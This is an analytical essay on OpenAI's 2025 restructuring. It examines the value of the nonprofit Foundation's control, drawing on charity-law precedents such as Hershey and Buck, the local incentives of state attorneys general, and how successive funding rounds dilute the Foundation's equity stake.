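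Donors gave OpenAI about $137 million in cash in its early years. *Built to benefit everyone* (Taylor, 2025), an announcement by the chair of OpenAI's board, put the Foundation's stake at about $130 billion by October 2025, more than 900 times as much. A charity with that much money could fund a great deal of medical research or AI safety work, while one that only appoints directors might go for years without improving any decision.

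The December plan was still a poor fit with the charity's purpose. It promised work in health care, education and science, but a hospital grant, for example, does little to ensure that AGI benefits everyone. The October 2025 version partly fixes this. Taylor writes that the Foundation will spend an initial $25 billion on health and "AI resilience", which covers technical work to reduce the risks of AI and increase its benefits. Money spent on AI resilience serves the same end as control, so it is no longer obvious that money and control are incomparable.

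The open letter's better objection to OpenAI's arithmetic is that the nonprofit already had a valuable economic interest in the company before any restructuring. The December plan would have exchanged that interest for shares, so none of the shares' value would have been payment for giving up control. The final deal supports this point, because the Foundation now has both a valuable stake and the power to appoint directors. To justify giving up control, a board would therefore have to count only the extra money it would get for doing so.

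### The price of control

Suppose investors offered the Foundation $25 billion to cancel its Class N stock while it kept all its ordinary shares. The amount is plausible because a $130 billion stake would gain about $33 billion if the company's share price rose by the same percentage as Hershey's did when charitable control seemed to be ending.

Call the payment P. Let q be the chance that the Foundation's control changes a dangerous decision for the better, and let H be the harm that the change avoids. Giving up control serves the purpose only if

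benefit of spending P > q × H

Assume first that each dollar the Foundation spends prevents one dollar of harm, so P is worth $25 billion. The table shows the value of control, q × H, for two sizes of disaster.

| Chance that control changes a dangerous decision (q) | Value of control if H is $1 trillion | Value of control if H is $10 trillion |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | $0.1 billion | $1 billion |
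| 0.1% | $1 billion | $10 billion |
| 1% | $10 billion | $100 billion |
| 10% | $100 billion | $1 trillion |

With a $1 trillion disaster, the Foundation should take the money unless q is above 2.5 percent. With a $10 trillion disaster, that threshold falls to 0.25 percent. If each dollar of the Foundation's grants prevented four dollars of harm, the thresholds would rise to 10 percent and 1 percent.

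The chance q is a product of several guesses. A dangerous decision has to come up, the Foundation's directors have to notice it and overrule the company, and overruling it has to help, which it won't if a competitor releases an equally dangerous model a month later. Suppose the chances are 10 percent that such a decision arises, 50 percent that the directors notice it, 20 percent that they then overrule the company, and 50 percent that this prevents the harm. Then q is 0.5 percent. For a $10 trillion disaster, control is worth $50 billion, and the Foundation should refuse the offer. If the directors would overrule the company only 2 percent of the time, q falls to 0.05 percent, control is worth $5 billion, and the Foundation should accept.

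The answer therefore depends on how the directors would behave in a crisis that hasn't happened yet. The hacking incident of July 2026 makes it hard to claim that dangerous decisions will never arise, but it provides much less evidence about the other chances. A full calculation would also subtract the harm that control might do, for example if the board blocked a useful medical system out of excessive caution.

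Some people who fear AGI would object to putting any dollar figure on H, because they think the disaster could be human extinction. On that view, every way of reducing the risk looks priceless, including control. If $25 billion of safety research would lower the chance of extinction by 0.2 percentage points and control would lower it by 0.1, a charity concerned with extinction should sell. The letter's claim that no price is high enough therefore depends on the premise that money cannot reduce the danger as much as control can. The letter asserts this but gives no estimate. The assertion is somewhat plausible, because few grants could match the power to halt a release at a leading AI company.

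A court would find this calculation much harder to check than the one for Hershey. Within a day of the news, investors with their own money at risk had put a price on the end of the trust's control, and two professors could later measure the reaction with a margin of error of about 10 percent. There is no comparable market evidence for q, and no record of many similar decisions from which to estimate it. One expert witness could put the chance of an override at 2 percent and another at 20 percent, and both could sound reasonable, though that difference is enough to reverse the answer.

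OpenAI's share price would not show whether the Foundation's control makes the public safer. Suppose the stock rose 25 percent on news that the Foundation was giving up control. Investors might have concluded that the Foundation was a clumsy owner that did nothing for safety, or that the company would now be free to take profitable risks whose harms fall mostly on other people. At Hershey, a higher price meant more money for the charity's purpose, with some doubt about how the trustees would use it, but a higher price at OpenAI could mean that public safety was about to suffer.

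An attorney general would do better to avoid the calculation and rely on *Queen of Angels*, in which the court did not let a hospital abandon its main purpose, even for another good cause. The state would then have to persuade a judge that control is part of OpenAI's main purpose, but it would not have to prove that control is worth more than $25 billion.

### A purpose that supports opposite choices

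The hospital's purpose was easy to apply because everyone agreed that a clinic was not a hospital. OpenAI's purpose has fitted almost every plan OpenAI has proposed. The organisation cited its mission as a reason to keep the nonprofit's control in 2019 and May 2025, and as a reason to end it in December 2024. A purpose that can justify either choice gives a judge little help in deciding between them.

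OpenAI has also changed the wording of its mission. Its 2015 goal was to advance "digital intelligence" in the way most likely to benefit humanity, free of any need for financial return. In its December 2024 post, OpenAI says that it "rephrased" the mission in 2019 and that both versions serve the same end. It also describes the mission as "a continuous objective" that extends beyond building any single system, and speaks of helping to build an "AGI economy" of chips, energy, data centres and models. Almost anything a successful AI company does could count as progress towards a mission described this way.

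A court would have to start from the certificate of incorporation, which courts in Delaware and California would read somewhat differently. According to the open letter's notes, Delaware courts follow the text's plain meaning and consider outside evidence only if the text is ambiguous. California courts will consider outside evidence that supports any meaning the words can reasonably bear. Years of statements by Altman and Brockman about why control matters would therefore be easier to use in a California court than in a Delaware one.

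The 2025 agreements made the purpose a little more definite by requiring the company to adopt the OpenAI Charter as its principles for carrying out the mission. In the Charter, OpenAI promises to stop competing with a rival that is about to reach AGI first and to help it instead, provided that the rival shares OpenAI's values and takes safety seriously. A company that only wanted to sell useful AI would have no reason to promise this. As Not For Private Gain observes, the promise shows that the mission might sometimes require OpenAI not to build something.

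But the clause is hard to enforce, because OpenAI can say that no competitor is close enough to AGI or that none shares its values. Not For Private Gain also argues that the promise would legally bind the company only if it were in the certificate of incorporation, and it isn't.

Nobody is in a good position to complain that OpenAI has departed from its purpose. Pupils and alumni of the Hershey school could at least describe what a change there had done to children, although a court refused to let the alumni sue. Someone complaining about OpenAI would have to say that a release had slightly raised a risk that everyone shares. They would have no injury to describe until something went wrong, and if it went badly wrong, a lawsuit about charitable purposes would come too late.

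Donors might fill part of the gap. Klick and Sitkoff reported in 2008 that almost half the states, including California, allowed donors as well as the attorney general to enforce a charitable trust. They favour donor enforcement because an elected attorney general ordinarily gains little from watching charities and may be tempted to please voters when a case becomes famous. But donors can have other interests too. Musk, the donor who sued OpenAI, owned a competitor.

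Courts also defer to boards. If directors commissioned a report that put q at 0.05 percent and took the $25 billion, a Delaware judge might well think 0.5 percent more likely and still let the decision stand. The open letter points to a limit in *Oberly v. Kirby*, under which even directors with no personal stake cannot approve a transaction that clearly threatens a charity's purpose or assets. But it is difficult to call a threat clear when estimating its size means multiplying four guesses.

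How the board reached its decision is easier to examine. Maryland's insurance commissioner criticised CareFirst's directors for barely discussing what they would lose by giving up nonprofit status, which he could establish from the record. The letter suggests similar questions for OpenAI's board, including what analysis it did, what alternatives it considered, and which directors stood to gain. A board that never tried to estimate the value of control would have trouble defending its decision on any view of the law. Directors who also serve on the company's board might get less deference, because they also owe a duty to the shareholders on the other side of the deal. But a careful board with good lawyers could satisfy all these tests and still give up control.

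### Whether the mission-only rule helps

Before the restructuring closed, OpenAI said the company's governing documents would require its mission to guide safety decisions at all times. The 2025 agreements turned this into a rule that the company's directors may consider only the mission in those decisions. The rule makes the purpose easier to enforce, but mainly against directors who act for an openly commercial reason.

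The advantage of the mission-only rule is that compliance depends on directors' reasons, which leave evidence. Suppose the minutes of a meeting show that directors released a model before its tests were finished because a quarterly revenue target depended on it. Under the usual rule for public benefit corporations, they could say that they had balanced safety against shareholders' interests. Under the mission-only rule, they would have no such defence, and nobody would have to estimate q to see that they had broken it. According to Not For Private Gain, the attorneys general could in principle step in if the Foundation failed to remove directors who undermined the mission, or if its safety committee allowed a dangerous model to be released for commercial reasons.

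Now suppose the directors record in the minutes that a delay would deprive millions of people of a useful tool and allow a less careful competitor to take the lead. Those reasons are about humanity, so the directors have followed the rule unless someone can prove that they didn't believe them or that no reasonable person could have. The state must then argue about probabilities again with a board that knows much more about the model.

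Directors can restate even a financial reason as a mission reason. Taylor writes that the Foundation's stake will be worth more as the company succeeds, which will pay for more philanthropy. OpenAI also says that serving all of humanity requires hundreds of billions of dollars and perhaps eventually trillions. If revenue advances the mission, a director who releases a model for the revenue can claim to have considered only the mission. The rule will be much weaker unless the attorneys general insist that money for future good works doesn't count as a safety reason.

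The rule also gives a state a more concrete argument against any future deal in which the Foundation gives up control. The Foundation would lose the approval rights that help protect the rule from amendment, and the company's board and other shareholders could then try to remove the rule without the Foundation's consent. An attorney general could tell a judge that the deal endangered a specific legal duty to put safety ahead of profit, which is much easier to describe than a small change in the probability of a disaster.

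## A worldwide public instead of a company town

The fourth premise is that the state represents the public concerned. The people of Hershey could vote for or against the attorney general, but hardly any of the people OpenAI is supposed to benefit can vote in California or Delaware. An attorney general can legally act for people who live elsewhere, so the premise holds for legal authority. But it is unreliable for predicting what an attorney general will do, because California gains from having OpenAI in the state whether or not the company follows its mission.

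### The town that fought the sale

About 14,000 people live in Hershey today, according to Kurie, and the town once relied on the company for much more than wages. Milton Hershey's businesses gave residents free medical care and cheap electricity, and he paid off the mortgage of every church. August Memmi, a township supervisor, later told Florida Trend that the town would lose its identity if it lost the company. In his 2002 petition, Attorney General Fisher warned that the region could also lose jobs, related businesses and tax revenue if the company were sold.

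*Whose Public?*, Brody's 2004 law-journal article on local bias in charity enforcement, describes the town's response. Residents put "Derail the Sale" signs on their lawns, started online petitions and gathered signatures to remove the trustees. The school's alumni association joined in, and the township's supervisors even voted to change the town's official name to Hershey.

Fisher told a television interviewer on 6 September that he was fighting for the people of Hershey and central Pennsylvania, and that running for governor had "absolutely no role" in the case. Within three weeks, his campaign had made an advertisement crediting him with saving 6,000 jobs by opposing the sale. His Democratic opponent, Ed Rendell, ran one accusing Fisher's office of telling the trustees to sell. Fisher lost by 53 percent to 44. Nobody can know what he would have done in a year without an election, but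 both campaigns clearly thought voters wanted the company to stay.

Legislators had similar reasons to act. The majority leader of the state senate had 1,700 Hershey employees in his district. After the vote on the new law, he said that the state had to "protect our economic assets", although the shares belonged to a charity.

Fisher's office defined the public narrowly in practice. One of his deputies told the appeal court that the office would "absolutely" try to intervene even if a buyer moved Hershey's operations to another part of Pennsylvania. Such a move could leave the state with just as many jobs, so the deputy was defending the area around the factory rather than the state as a whole.

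The trust's beneficiaries, the schoolchildren, were too young to vote. The voters who moved the state to act were outsiders to the charity who happened to want it to keep its shares. One resident didn't see why the town should suffer "so underprivileged kids can be privileged". Like the children, most of OpenAI's beneficiaries have a legal claim on the charity's work but can't vote for the official who enforces it.

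### An attorney general for all of humanity

The case for letting a state attorney general represent humanity starts from the idea that he enforces a charity's purpose as its founders wrote it. Brody argues that a charity's public is the group that its creators, funders and board chose to serve, which may have little overlap with the voters who elect him. On this view, it doesn't matter where the beneficiaries live.

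California's attorney general took a strict view of written purposes in the dispute over the Buck Trust. Beryl Buck had left oil stock worth about $10 million to help needy people in Marin County, one of the richest counties in the country. Ten years later the stock was worth $400 million. The San Francisco Foundation, which distributed the income, asked a court to let it spend some of the income elsewhere in the Bay Area. The attorney general objected that the foundation could still follow Buck's instructions, and in 1986 the court agreed.

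The result may have been a poor use of $400 million, but the principle helps people outside California in OpenAI's case. If the state holds a charity to serving one wealthy county because the donor chose that county, it should also hold OpenAI to serving all of humanity. An attorney general who let the Foundation serve mainly Californians would be allowing the kind of departure from a charity's intended beneficiaries that his predecessor opposed.

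Courts can also correct an attorney general who favours his own state. When a retirement home for sailors wanted to move from Staten Island to North Carolina, New York's attorney general objected that the new site was remote and offered less than New York City did. A judge approved the move in 1972, noting that in recent years fewer than 15 percent of residents had lived in the city before entering the home.

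The 2025 agreements do not limit the beneficiaries to one state. Delaware's attorney general claims to represent all of humanity, and paragraph 5 of the California Attorney General's memorandum recognises that the Foundation's directors owe duties to its "public beneficiaries".

But an attorney general who speaks for a charity's beneficiaries cannot necessarily sue everyone who harms them. In *Lefkowitz v. Lebensfeld* (1980), New York's attorney general sued several companies to make them pay overdue dividends to charities that owned their shares. The state's highest court held that he could not sue third parties in the charities' place, though he could sue the people running a charity if they breached their duties. California and Delaware courts need not follow that decision, but if they did, an attorney general acting for humanity could sue the Foundation's directors over how they used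 their control and would need another legal basis to sue the company.

An attorney general would also have no good way to find out what humanity wants. A patient in a country with few doctors might want OpenAI to release a capable medical model immediately, while someone who expects AI to cause a disaster would want OpenAI to hold it back, and both are beneficiaries. He could hear from people in Hershey by visiting the town, but he can only guess at the wishes of eight billion people. A court may see no reason to prefer his guess to the Foundation's.

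### Why local interests may prevail

The argument against relying on a state official is that his voters and his state's budget are local. Brody calls it "most worrisome" that when attorneys general favour their own communities, no state regulator has an interest in protecting a national or international charity's beneficiaries.

Brody gives the example of the Terra Foundation, which ran a museum of American art in Chicago and another in Giverny, France. Its articles of incorporation set no geographic limit. When some directors wanted to discuss moving the Chicago collection to Washington, Illinois's attorney general argued that the charity existed mainly for the people of Illinois. A 2001 settlement required the art to stay in the state for 50 years and, for at least 25 years, a majority of the directors to be Illinois residents. Brody had advised the losing directors about a court filing,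 so she was not a neutral observer.

Missouri's attorney general made a similar request of the $1.6 billion Kauffman Foundation in 2004. He accepted that its founder had set no geographic limit, but still recommended that the foundation promise a substantial part of its spending to the Kansas City area and require a unanimous board vote before moving its headquarters. New York's legislature allowed the insurer Empire Blue Cross to convert to a for-profit company on condition that 95 percent of the proceeds went to the state itself.

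Brody wrote about such cases because they troubled her, and she acknowledges that anecdotes are not data. The cases show that officials sometimes treat a charity as having a local purpose when it has none, but they don't show how often this happens.

### Jobs and headquarters in California's memorandum

California's memorandum with OpenAI also focuses heavily on local benefits. Six of its nine opening recitals concern OpenAI's ties to California or its value to the state. They cite thousands of jobs and over a billion dollars a year in economic impact from OpenAI, along with promises of more hiring, more office space and "material" tax revenue. The word "humanity" appears once in the document, in a recital about the talent and ideas available in California. In paragraph 6, the parties agree that the nonprofit's charitable assets in the state "benefit the People of California".

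OpenAI had appealed to these interests in its May 2025 letter to Bonta. Its lawyers described partnerships with local nonprofits, a new advisory commission, most of whose members had led Californian organisations, and a $50 million research programme that included Caltech and the California State University system. They wrote that the commission would help OpenAI's technology benefit "the citizens of California and beyond".

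Recitals ordinarily give background and don't create duties, so the ones about jobs don't weaken the safety terms. The headquarters commitment is in paragraph 1 of the agreement itself, which says that both the Foundation and the company will have their headquarters in California, subject to the Foundation's ability to advance the mission and to both boards' duties under Delaware law. So the boards could decide that those duties required a move, as long as the Foundation gave the usual 21 days' notice.

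The headquarters clause has one benefit for people outside California: it helps preserve the state's authority over the charity, which is based on OpenAI's presence there. If OpenAI moved to Texas, Delaware's attorney general would keep her authority, but California's might have to defend his in court. Two supervisors are probably better than one for beneficiaries who cannot sue. But this benefit doesn't explain the recitals about jobs and taxes, which would be just as true if the Foundation had no control over the company.

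Delaware has a smaller local interest, because OpenAI is incorporated there but has its main offices elsewhere. A statement from Senator Chris Coons's office praises the agreement for reinforcing Delaware's position "at the forefront of corporate governance". It also describes the Foundation as focused on "Americans' best interests", which leaves out about 96 percent of the people covered by the charity's stated purpose.

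### What California would lose if OpenAI left

California has a lot to lose if AI companies leave. The Los Angeles Times cites an August 2026 report that the state attracted $366 billion in AI-related venture capital that year, half of it linked to OpenAI and Anthropic. According to budget projections, the money helped turn a multibillion-dollar state deficit into a surplus.

OpenAI's executives apparently understood that this gave them leverage. In September 2025, unnamed sources told the Wall Street Journal that leaving the state was a last resort. A spokesperson said there were no concrete plans to move, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI leaders have discussed leaving California, according to the Wall Street Journal*. SFist (2025) pointed out that a departure would embarrass Governor Gavin Newsom, who was positioning himself to run for president and did not want California to seem hostile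 to business.

Malik (2026), in *OpenAI's Pledge To Stay In California Helped Clear Path*, relays a press report that Altman personally assured Bonta that OpenAI would stay and expand in California. This suggests the company's location mattered in the negotiations but doesn't show that Bonta gave up any safety term in return.

At Hershey, local voters wanted the trust to keep control because they expected a buyer to cut jobs, so Pennsylvania's attorney general would have angered them by allowing a sale. Strict enforcement and local employment went together there, but they could easily conflict at OpenAI. If the Foundation proposed to give up its special stock, and the company promised to build a large new campus in San Francisco if the state didn't object, California's attorney general might gain votes by accepting the offer.

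A rough calculation shows how large the conflict could be. In the earlier example, the Foundation's control is worth $50 billion to the world because it might prevent a disaster. California has about 39 million of the world's roughly 8 billion people, so if the harm fell equally on everyone, Californians' share of that $50 billion would be about $250 million. If it fell in proportion to economic output, of which California produces roughly 4 percent, their share would be $2 billion. OpenAI's stated contribution to the state's economy would exceed even $2 billion within two years. An attorney general who counted only Californians might therefore give up control worth $50 billion to the world in order to keep the company in the state for a few more years.

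This may be too pessimistic about elected officials. A global disaster would hurt Californians too, and voters who fear one may not care what share of the losses would be theirs. An attorney general can also win votes by standing up to a powerful company. Bonta sued OpenAI in November 2026, which counts against the claim that California depends too heavily on the company to act. But even an attorney general who is willing to confront OpenAI has more reason to pursue harms to Californians than harms to people abroad.

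### Who speaks for people who cannot vote

The nearest thing to Hershey's lawn-sign campaign is EyesOnOpenAI, a coalition of Californian foundations, unions and nonprofits. Kurie puts its membership at more than sixty and writes that it cannot force the state to act, but can make doing nothing politically damaging.

Californian groups began pressing Bonta well before the restructuring. In January 2025 some of them asked him to protect OpenAI's charitable assets (San Francisco Foundation, *Coalition Request for Attorney General Action*, 2025). About 60 organisations, led by the San Francisco Foundation and LatinoProsperity, submitted the April petition. It was a formal step that obliged him to respond, according to Bloomberg Law's *Block OpenAI For-Profit Conversion, California Petitioners Urge* (2025).

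The coalition's pressure seems to have helped. The Decoder, citing the Journal, reports that people inside OpenAI saw the May 2025 decision to keep the nonprofit in control as a setback for Altman and his investors, but necessary to calm the growing opposition. Musk and the attorneys general were also pressuring OpenAI, so nobody can say how much the coalition achieved by itself.

The coalition continued to press Bonta after the deal. In May 2026 it asked him to revisit the agreement because of evidence from the Musk trial, according to the Economic Security Project's *EyesOnOpenAI Coalition* (2026). It also asked him to investigate OpenAI's contract with the chip company Cerebras as possible self-dealing by senior leaders, Russell reported in the Sacramento Bee.

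The coalition still represents a worldwide public only through Californians, and its main demand has often been money, as in the April petition. Lorena Gonzalez, president of the California Federation of Labor Unions, told the Journal that OpenAI's profits should go back to the people who would have received them if it had remained a nonprofit. Supporters cited the insurer HealthNet, whose charitable assets had gone to a foundation. The San Francisco Foundation's *Calling on California Attorney General to protect OpenAI charitable assets* quotes one supporter on serving the public "in California and beyond."

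Groups with these priorities might accept a deal in which the Foundation gave up control and Californian charities received several billion dollars. Some members could benefit from it, since they run or fund charities in the state. This gives people elsewhere a reason not to rely on these groups to defend the Foundation's control of the company, even if the groups are sincere.

OpenAI's competitors have also claimed to defend its charitable purpose. The Markup (2025) reports that Meta, which was building its own AI models, urged Bonta in a December 2024 letter to stop OpenAI from becoming a for-profit company. Competitors can afford good lawyers and may have sound legal arguments, but they would also benefit if a dispute over charity law kept OpenAI from raising money.

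### How other states have acted

States without authority over the Foundation have used consumer-protection law, which applies when a company harms or misleads their residents. Kentucky sued the chatbot company Character.AI early in 2026. Bloomberg Government's *Kentucky Lawsuit Offers Blueprint for States to Sue AI Chatbots* (2026) calls the suit the first state action against an AI chatbot.

Florida sued OpenAI and Altman on 1 June 2026. Its attorney general, James Uthmeier, alleged that they had marketed ChatGPT to the public, including children, while concealing serious risks. The headline and opening of his office's *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI* refer to deception and harm affecting Floridians.

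Later that month, 42 state attorneys general, at least 40 of them from outside California and Delaware, opened a joint investigation of OpenAI. Stan (2026), in *42 state AGs probe OpenAI days after IPO filing*, reports that New York served a subpoena for documents on advertising, health data, efforts to keep users engaged, and the treatment of children and older people. OpenAI said it was cooperating.

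These cases can help people outside the states that bring them. If Florida forced OpenAI to add a safeguard for children, adding it everywhere might be cheaper than maintaining a separate version of ChatGPT for one state. An investigation by 42 states is also harder to escape by moving headquarters, because each state's authority comes from the users who live there.

But consumer law gives these states little say over who controls the company. Florida named the OpenAI Foundation as a defendant, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Florida Attorney General filed lawsuit against OpenAI and its chief executive officer*. The orders Florida seeks, as listed by the privacy group EPIC, would make OpenAI obey the state's law on deceptive practices, limit its use of children's data and stop misrepresenting ChatGPT as safe. None of them would prevent the Foundation from giving up its Class N stock.

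## Capital needs and the dilution of control

The Hershey trust has kept its majority for so long partly because the chocolate company was profitable and did not need to keep finding new shareholders. The trust could lose control only by selling its own shares, and a court can stop such a sale. OpenAI repeatedly sells new shares to pay for computing power, and each sale can look like routine fundraising even as it reduces the charity's percentage stake.

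The argument's last premise is that control can survive dilution. So far it has, because the Foundation holds special stock that lets it appoint the company's directors no matter how little of the company it owns. But no class of stock can stop investors from attaching conditions to their money, or employees from threatening to leave. In November 2023, such pressure defeated a board that had complete legal control.

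### How ordinary share sales end a majority

Suppose a charity owns all of a company, every share has one vote, and the company raises money by selling new shares. If the buyers receive a fraction f of the enlarged company, each existing holder keeps 1 − f of their previous percentage. After n rounds of the same size, the charity holds

(1 − f)ⁿ

The table shows what happens if every round sells 15 percent of the enlarged company.

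| Rounds completed | Charity's share of the votes |
|---|---|
| 0 | 100% |
| 1 | 85% |
| 2 | 72% |
| 3 | 61% |
| 4 | 52% |
| 5 | 44% |

The charity loses its majority in the fifth round. It might keep winning elections for a while with 44 percent if the other shares belong to thousands of people who seldom vote together, so it could be hard to say when control ended.

An attorney general would struggle to choose which round to challenge, whereas the Hershey case involved one block of shares and a deadline for bids. Suing over the first round would mean asking a judge to keep money from a company that the charity still controlled by a wide margin. The charity loses control in the fifth round, but that round sells the same 15 percent as the other four, and the company could truthfully call it fundraising. The buyers' money also goes to the company, so the charity gets nothing that a court could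 compare with the value of the control it lost.

In March 2026 OpenAI raised $122 billion at a valuation of $852 billion, selling 14.3 percent of the enlarged company. A charity that held 51 percent of the votes before that round would have held less than 44 percent after it.

A shareholder can avoid dilution by buying a proportional part of each new issue. To stay at 26 percent, the Foundation would have had to invest about $32 billion in the March round. It began 2025 with about $14 million on hand, according to the report that Slashdot excerpts, and almost all of its wealth since then has been OpenAI stock and rights to more. It could have raised $32 billion only by selling or borrowing against the holdings it was trying to keep.

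### The Foundation's equity since October 2025

When the restructuring closed, the Foundation held 26 percent of the equity, Microsoft held roughly 27 percent, and employees and other investors held the remaining 47 percent, according to OpenAI. If each share had carried one vote, the Foundation would have lost control at closing.

The March figures are reliable because OpenAI announced them. The Rio Times' *OpenAI Reportedly Raises US$11 Billion* (2026) notes that the $852 billion valuation includes the new money, so the company was worth $730 billion before the round. The November round is less certain. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI completes $11 billion portion of funding at $1.25 trillion value* cites Bloomberg's unnamed sources, who put the first part at roughly $11 billion and the possible total at $20 billion. The Rio Times found no written statement from OpenAI about the round. Journal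 du Net's *OpenAI lève 11 milliards de dollars* (2026) reports that the finance chief, Sarah Friar, did confirm the $1.25 trillion valuation on television, and describes that figure as the value before the new money.

The first row of the table gives OpenAI's own figures, and the others are estimates based on the reported rounds. The last row uses the $60 billion that OpenAI hopes to raise in its initial public offering.

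| Event | Foundation's share of the equity | Value of the stake |
|---|---|---|
| Restructuring, October 2025 | 26% | $130 billion |
| March 2026: $122 billion raised | 22.3% | $190 billion |
| November 2026: $11 billion raised | 22.1% | $278 billion |
| If the November round reaches $20 billion | 21.9% | $278 billion |
| If OpenAI then sells $60 billion of shares to the public at the same price | 20.9% | $278 billion |

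These estimates assume that the Foundation neither bought nor sold shares and that OpenAI issued no new ones. Any shares issued for employees or acquisitions would lower the true percentages. In September 2026, Not For Private Gain valued the stake at "close to $200 billion", which fits 22 percent of $852 billion better than 26 percent, which would be $222 billion. Some people still use the old figure of 26 percent, as Bracy (2026) did in July in *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status*, written with Orson Aguilar.

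The Foundation's stake fell by about four percentage points but more than doubled in value. Selling new shares at a fair price reduces a charity's influence without making it poorer. A regulator who checked only whether the charity was getting full value, as Washington's insurance commissioner did with Premera, might therefore find nothing wrong with any of these rounds.

Each dollar of new investment dilutes the Foundation's stake less as OpenAI's valuation rises. The March round reduced the stake by 3.7 percentage points, and raising $20 billion in November would reduce it by about a third of a point. If OpenAI's valuation fell sharply and the company still needed $100 billion a year, the stake would shrink much faster.

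The Foundation's warrant, which OpenAI says runs for 15 years, might eventually restore some of the lost equity. By the estimates above, the share price had slightly more than doubled by November 2026, far short of the tenfold rise that the warrant requires. The company's valuation rose two and a half times over the same period, but part of that rise was cash from new investors.

The US government could become another shareholder. In July 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had proposed giving Washington 5 percent of the company, under a plan in which other leading AI developers would do the same. Avcioglu (2026), in *OpenAI proposes 5% stake for US government amid Washington pressure*, values the stake at $42.6 billion in March prices. If the company issued new shares to the government after a $20 billion November round, the Foundation's stake would fall from 21.9 percent to 20.8.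 If the shares came from the Foundation's own holding, its stake would fall to 16.9 percent and no other investor would lose anything. Not For Private Gain has asked OpenAI to rule out taking the shares from the Foundation. The Foundation's directors would have an obvious conflict of interest if they had to decide, because most of them also sit on the company's board.

### What the Class N stock protects

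When OpenAI announced in May 2025 that its nonprofit would stay in control, it did not explain how. Michael Dorff, who directs a business-law institute at UCLA, described the options in Engadget's *OpenAI’s new for-profit plan leaves many unanswered questions*. The nonprofit could hold most of the ordinary shares, which would put it in charge "at least for a while," or it could hold shares with extra votes. He thought a class of stock with the right to elect a majority of the board would be better still.

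OpenAI went further and gave the Class N stock the right to appoint every director, however many ordinary shares the company issues. The company's certificate of incorporation authorises 17,870,000,001 common shares and 5,517,192,706 preferred shares, according to Donovan's *OpenAI Officially Forms Delaware Public Benefit Corporation*. The one common share above 17,870,000,000 may be the Class N stock, which Bracy describes as one special share.

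Other shareholders can still remove directors by a two-thirds vote, up to three a year on a board of nine, and dilution makes it harder for the Foundation to block a removal. When the restructuring closed, removing a director against the Foundation's wishes took about 90 percent of the other shares. With the Foundation at 22 percent, it takes about 85 percent, and if the Foundation sold all its ordinary shares, it would take 67 percent. These figures assume that every share carries one vote and that everyone votes.

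On the same assumptions, Microsoft has the deciding vote on removing a director whom the Foundation wants to keep. At the closing, shareholders other than Microsoft and the Foundation held 47 percent, well short of the two-thirds needed. The 2026 rounds would have raised their share to about 55 percent if Microsoft bought none of the new shares, so they still need Microsoft's support. The Foundation would appoint the replacement, but a director who expected Microsoft to vote for removal might change course before the vote.

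The Foundation must approve any new Class N stock and most other new stock that can vote on directors, but paragraph 7 of the California Attorney General's memorandum exempts Class B common stock issued in an acquisition or similar deal. The Foundation alone appoints directors, so this exception probably matters most for votes to remove them. If Class B shares count in those votes, the company could reduce the Foundation's share of the vote by issuing Class B stock to buy another business.

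The approval rights do not cover shares with no vote on directors. The company can sell as many of those as investors will buy, and the Foundation has no separate veto over the dilution of its equity. It could only replace the directors who approved the sale, most of whom also sit on the Foundation's board.

### Hershey and Novo Nordisk

Other charities have kept control of listed companies with a minority of the equity, but they have usually done it with extra votes.

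| Company | Charity's share of the equity | Charity's power over the board |
|---|---|---|
| Hershey, 2002 | 31% | 77% of the votes |
| Hershey, today | about 28% | about 80% of the votes |
| Novo Nordisk, recent years | about 28% | about 77% of the votes |
| OpenAI, November 2026 | about 22% (estimate) | Appoints every director |

Hershey's two share classes protect the trust's control well but not completely. A holder with 77 percent of the votes loses its majority once new shares increase total votes by 54 percent. Hershey has not come close to that point.

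Novo Nordisk, the Danish drug maker, works in much the same way. The Novo Nordisk Foundation owns all the A shares through a holding company, and each A share has ten times as many votes as a B share, which the public can buy. In late 2025 the foundation was the only nonprofit with more assets than the OpenAI Foundation, according to *The OpenAI Governance Transition*.

On paper, the Class N stock gives OpenAI's charity a stronger position than the charities that control Hershey and Novo Nordisk, since no number of new shares can outvote the Foundation when it appoints directors. But Hershey and Novo Nordisk are profitable and can pay their bills without new investors, so their charities can turn away an investor who dislikes the arrangement. The two companies are good evidence that a charity can control a listed company for decades, but we can infer very little from them about a company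 that needs tens of billions of dollars from outsiders every year.

### Investors' conditions

OpenAI's investors have used their money to change its structure before. In October 2024 they put in $6.6 billion on the condition that OpenAI become a for-profit business within two years. If it failed, the investment would become debt, according to Engadget. Debt, unlike equity, has to be repaid, and OpenAI could not easily have repaid it because it had lost around $5 billion that year and had never made a profit.

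Two months later, OpenAI cited its investors' wishes as a reason for ending the nonprofit's control. In a December 2024 post, it wrote that investors wanted to back it but "need conventional equity and less structural bespokeness." SoftBank's investment came with a similar condition, which put another $20 billion at risk. These investors had no vote on OpenAI's structure, but they could influence it by attaching conditions to their funding.

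Investors who wanted "conventional equity" may have objected to the limit on their profits or to the charity's power to overrule the business. OpenAI's first plan would have removed both, but the revised plan removed only the limit. Sam Altman told employees that OpenAI was moving to "a normal capital structure where everyone has stock," and the nonprofit kept the power to choose the board.

Investors continued to fund OpenAI after it announced that the nonprofit would stay in control. In August 2025, three months after the announcement, it raised $8.3 billion at a $300 billion valuation, months earlier than planned. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Raises New Funding to Hit $300 Billion Valuation* reports that the round was five times oversubscribed, which means investors wanted to put in about $41 billion. The restructuring was still unfinished, and some of them may have hoped for weaker nonprofit control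 than the states eventually accepted. By the March 2026 round, the agreements had been public for five months, so investors could see how much control the nonprofit would keep.

This is strong evidence against the claim that nobody would finance a company under a charity's control, but it doesn't show that control costs nothing. OpenAI's shares did not trade on an exchange in May 2025, so there was no share-price reaction to study, as there was at Hershey. There is also no otherwise identical company without a charity to compare it with. Investors may have accepted a lower price because of the Foundation, or they may have assumed that it would never use its power. By one critic's account, Altman had chosen most of the board, which could have led investors to assume this.

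OpenAI raised less than it wanted in November 2026. Nairametrics' *OpenAI secures $11 billion in fresh funding at $1.25 trillion valuation* (2026) reports that it first sought $30 billion or more at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion, then cut its target to between $15 billion and $20 billion. Investors were worried about the whole industry's spending on data centres, so it would be a mistake to blame the Foundation for the shortfall. CNA's *OpenAI gets $11 billion funding at $1.25 trillion valuation, source says* reports that some investors had lowered their valuation of Anthropic from roughly $2 trillion to $1.5 trillion.

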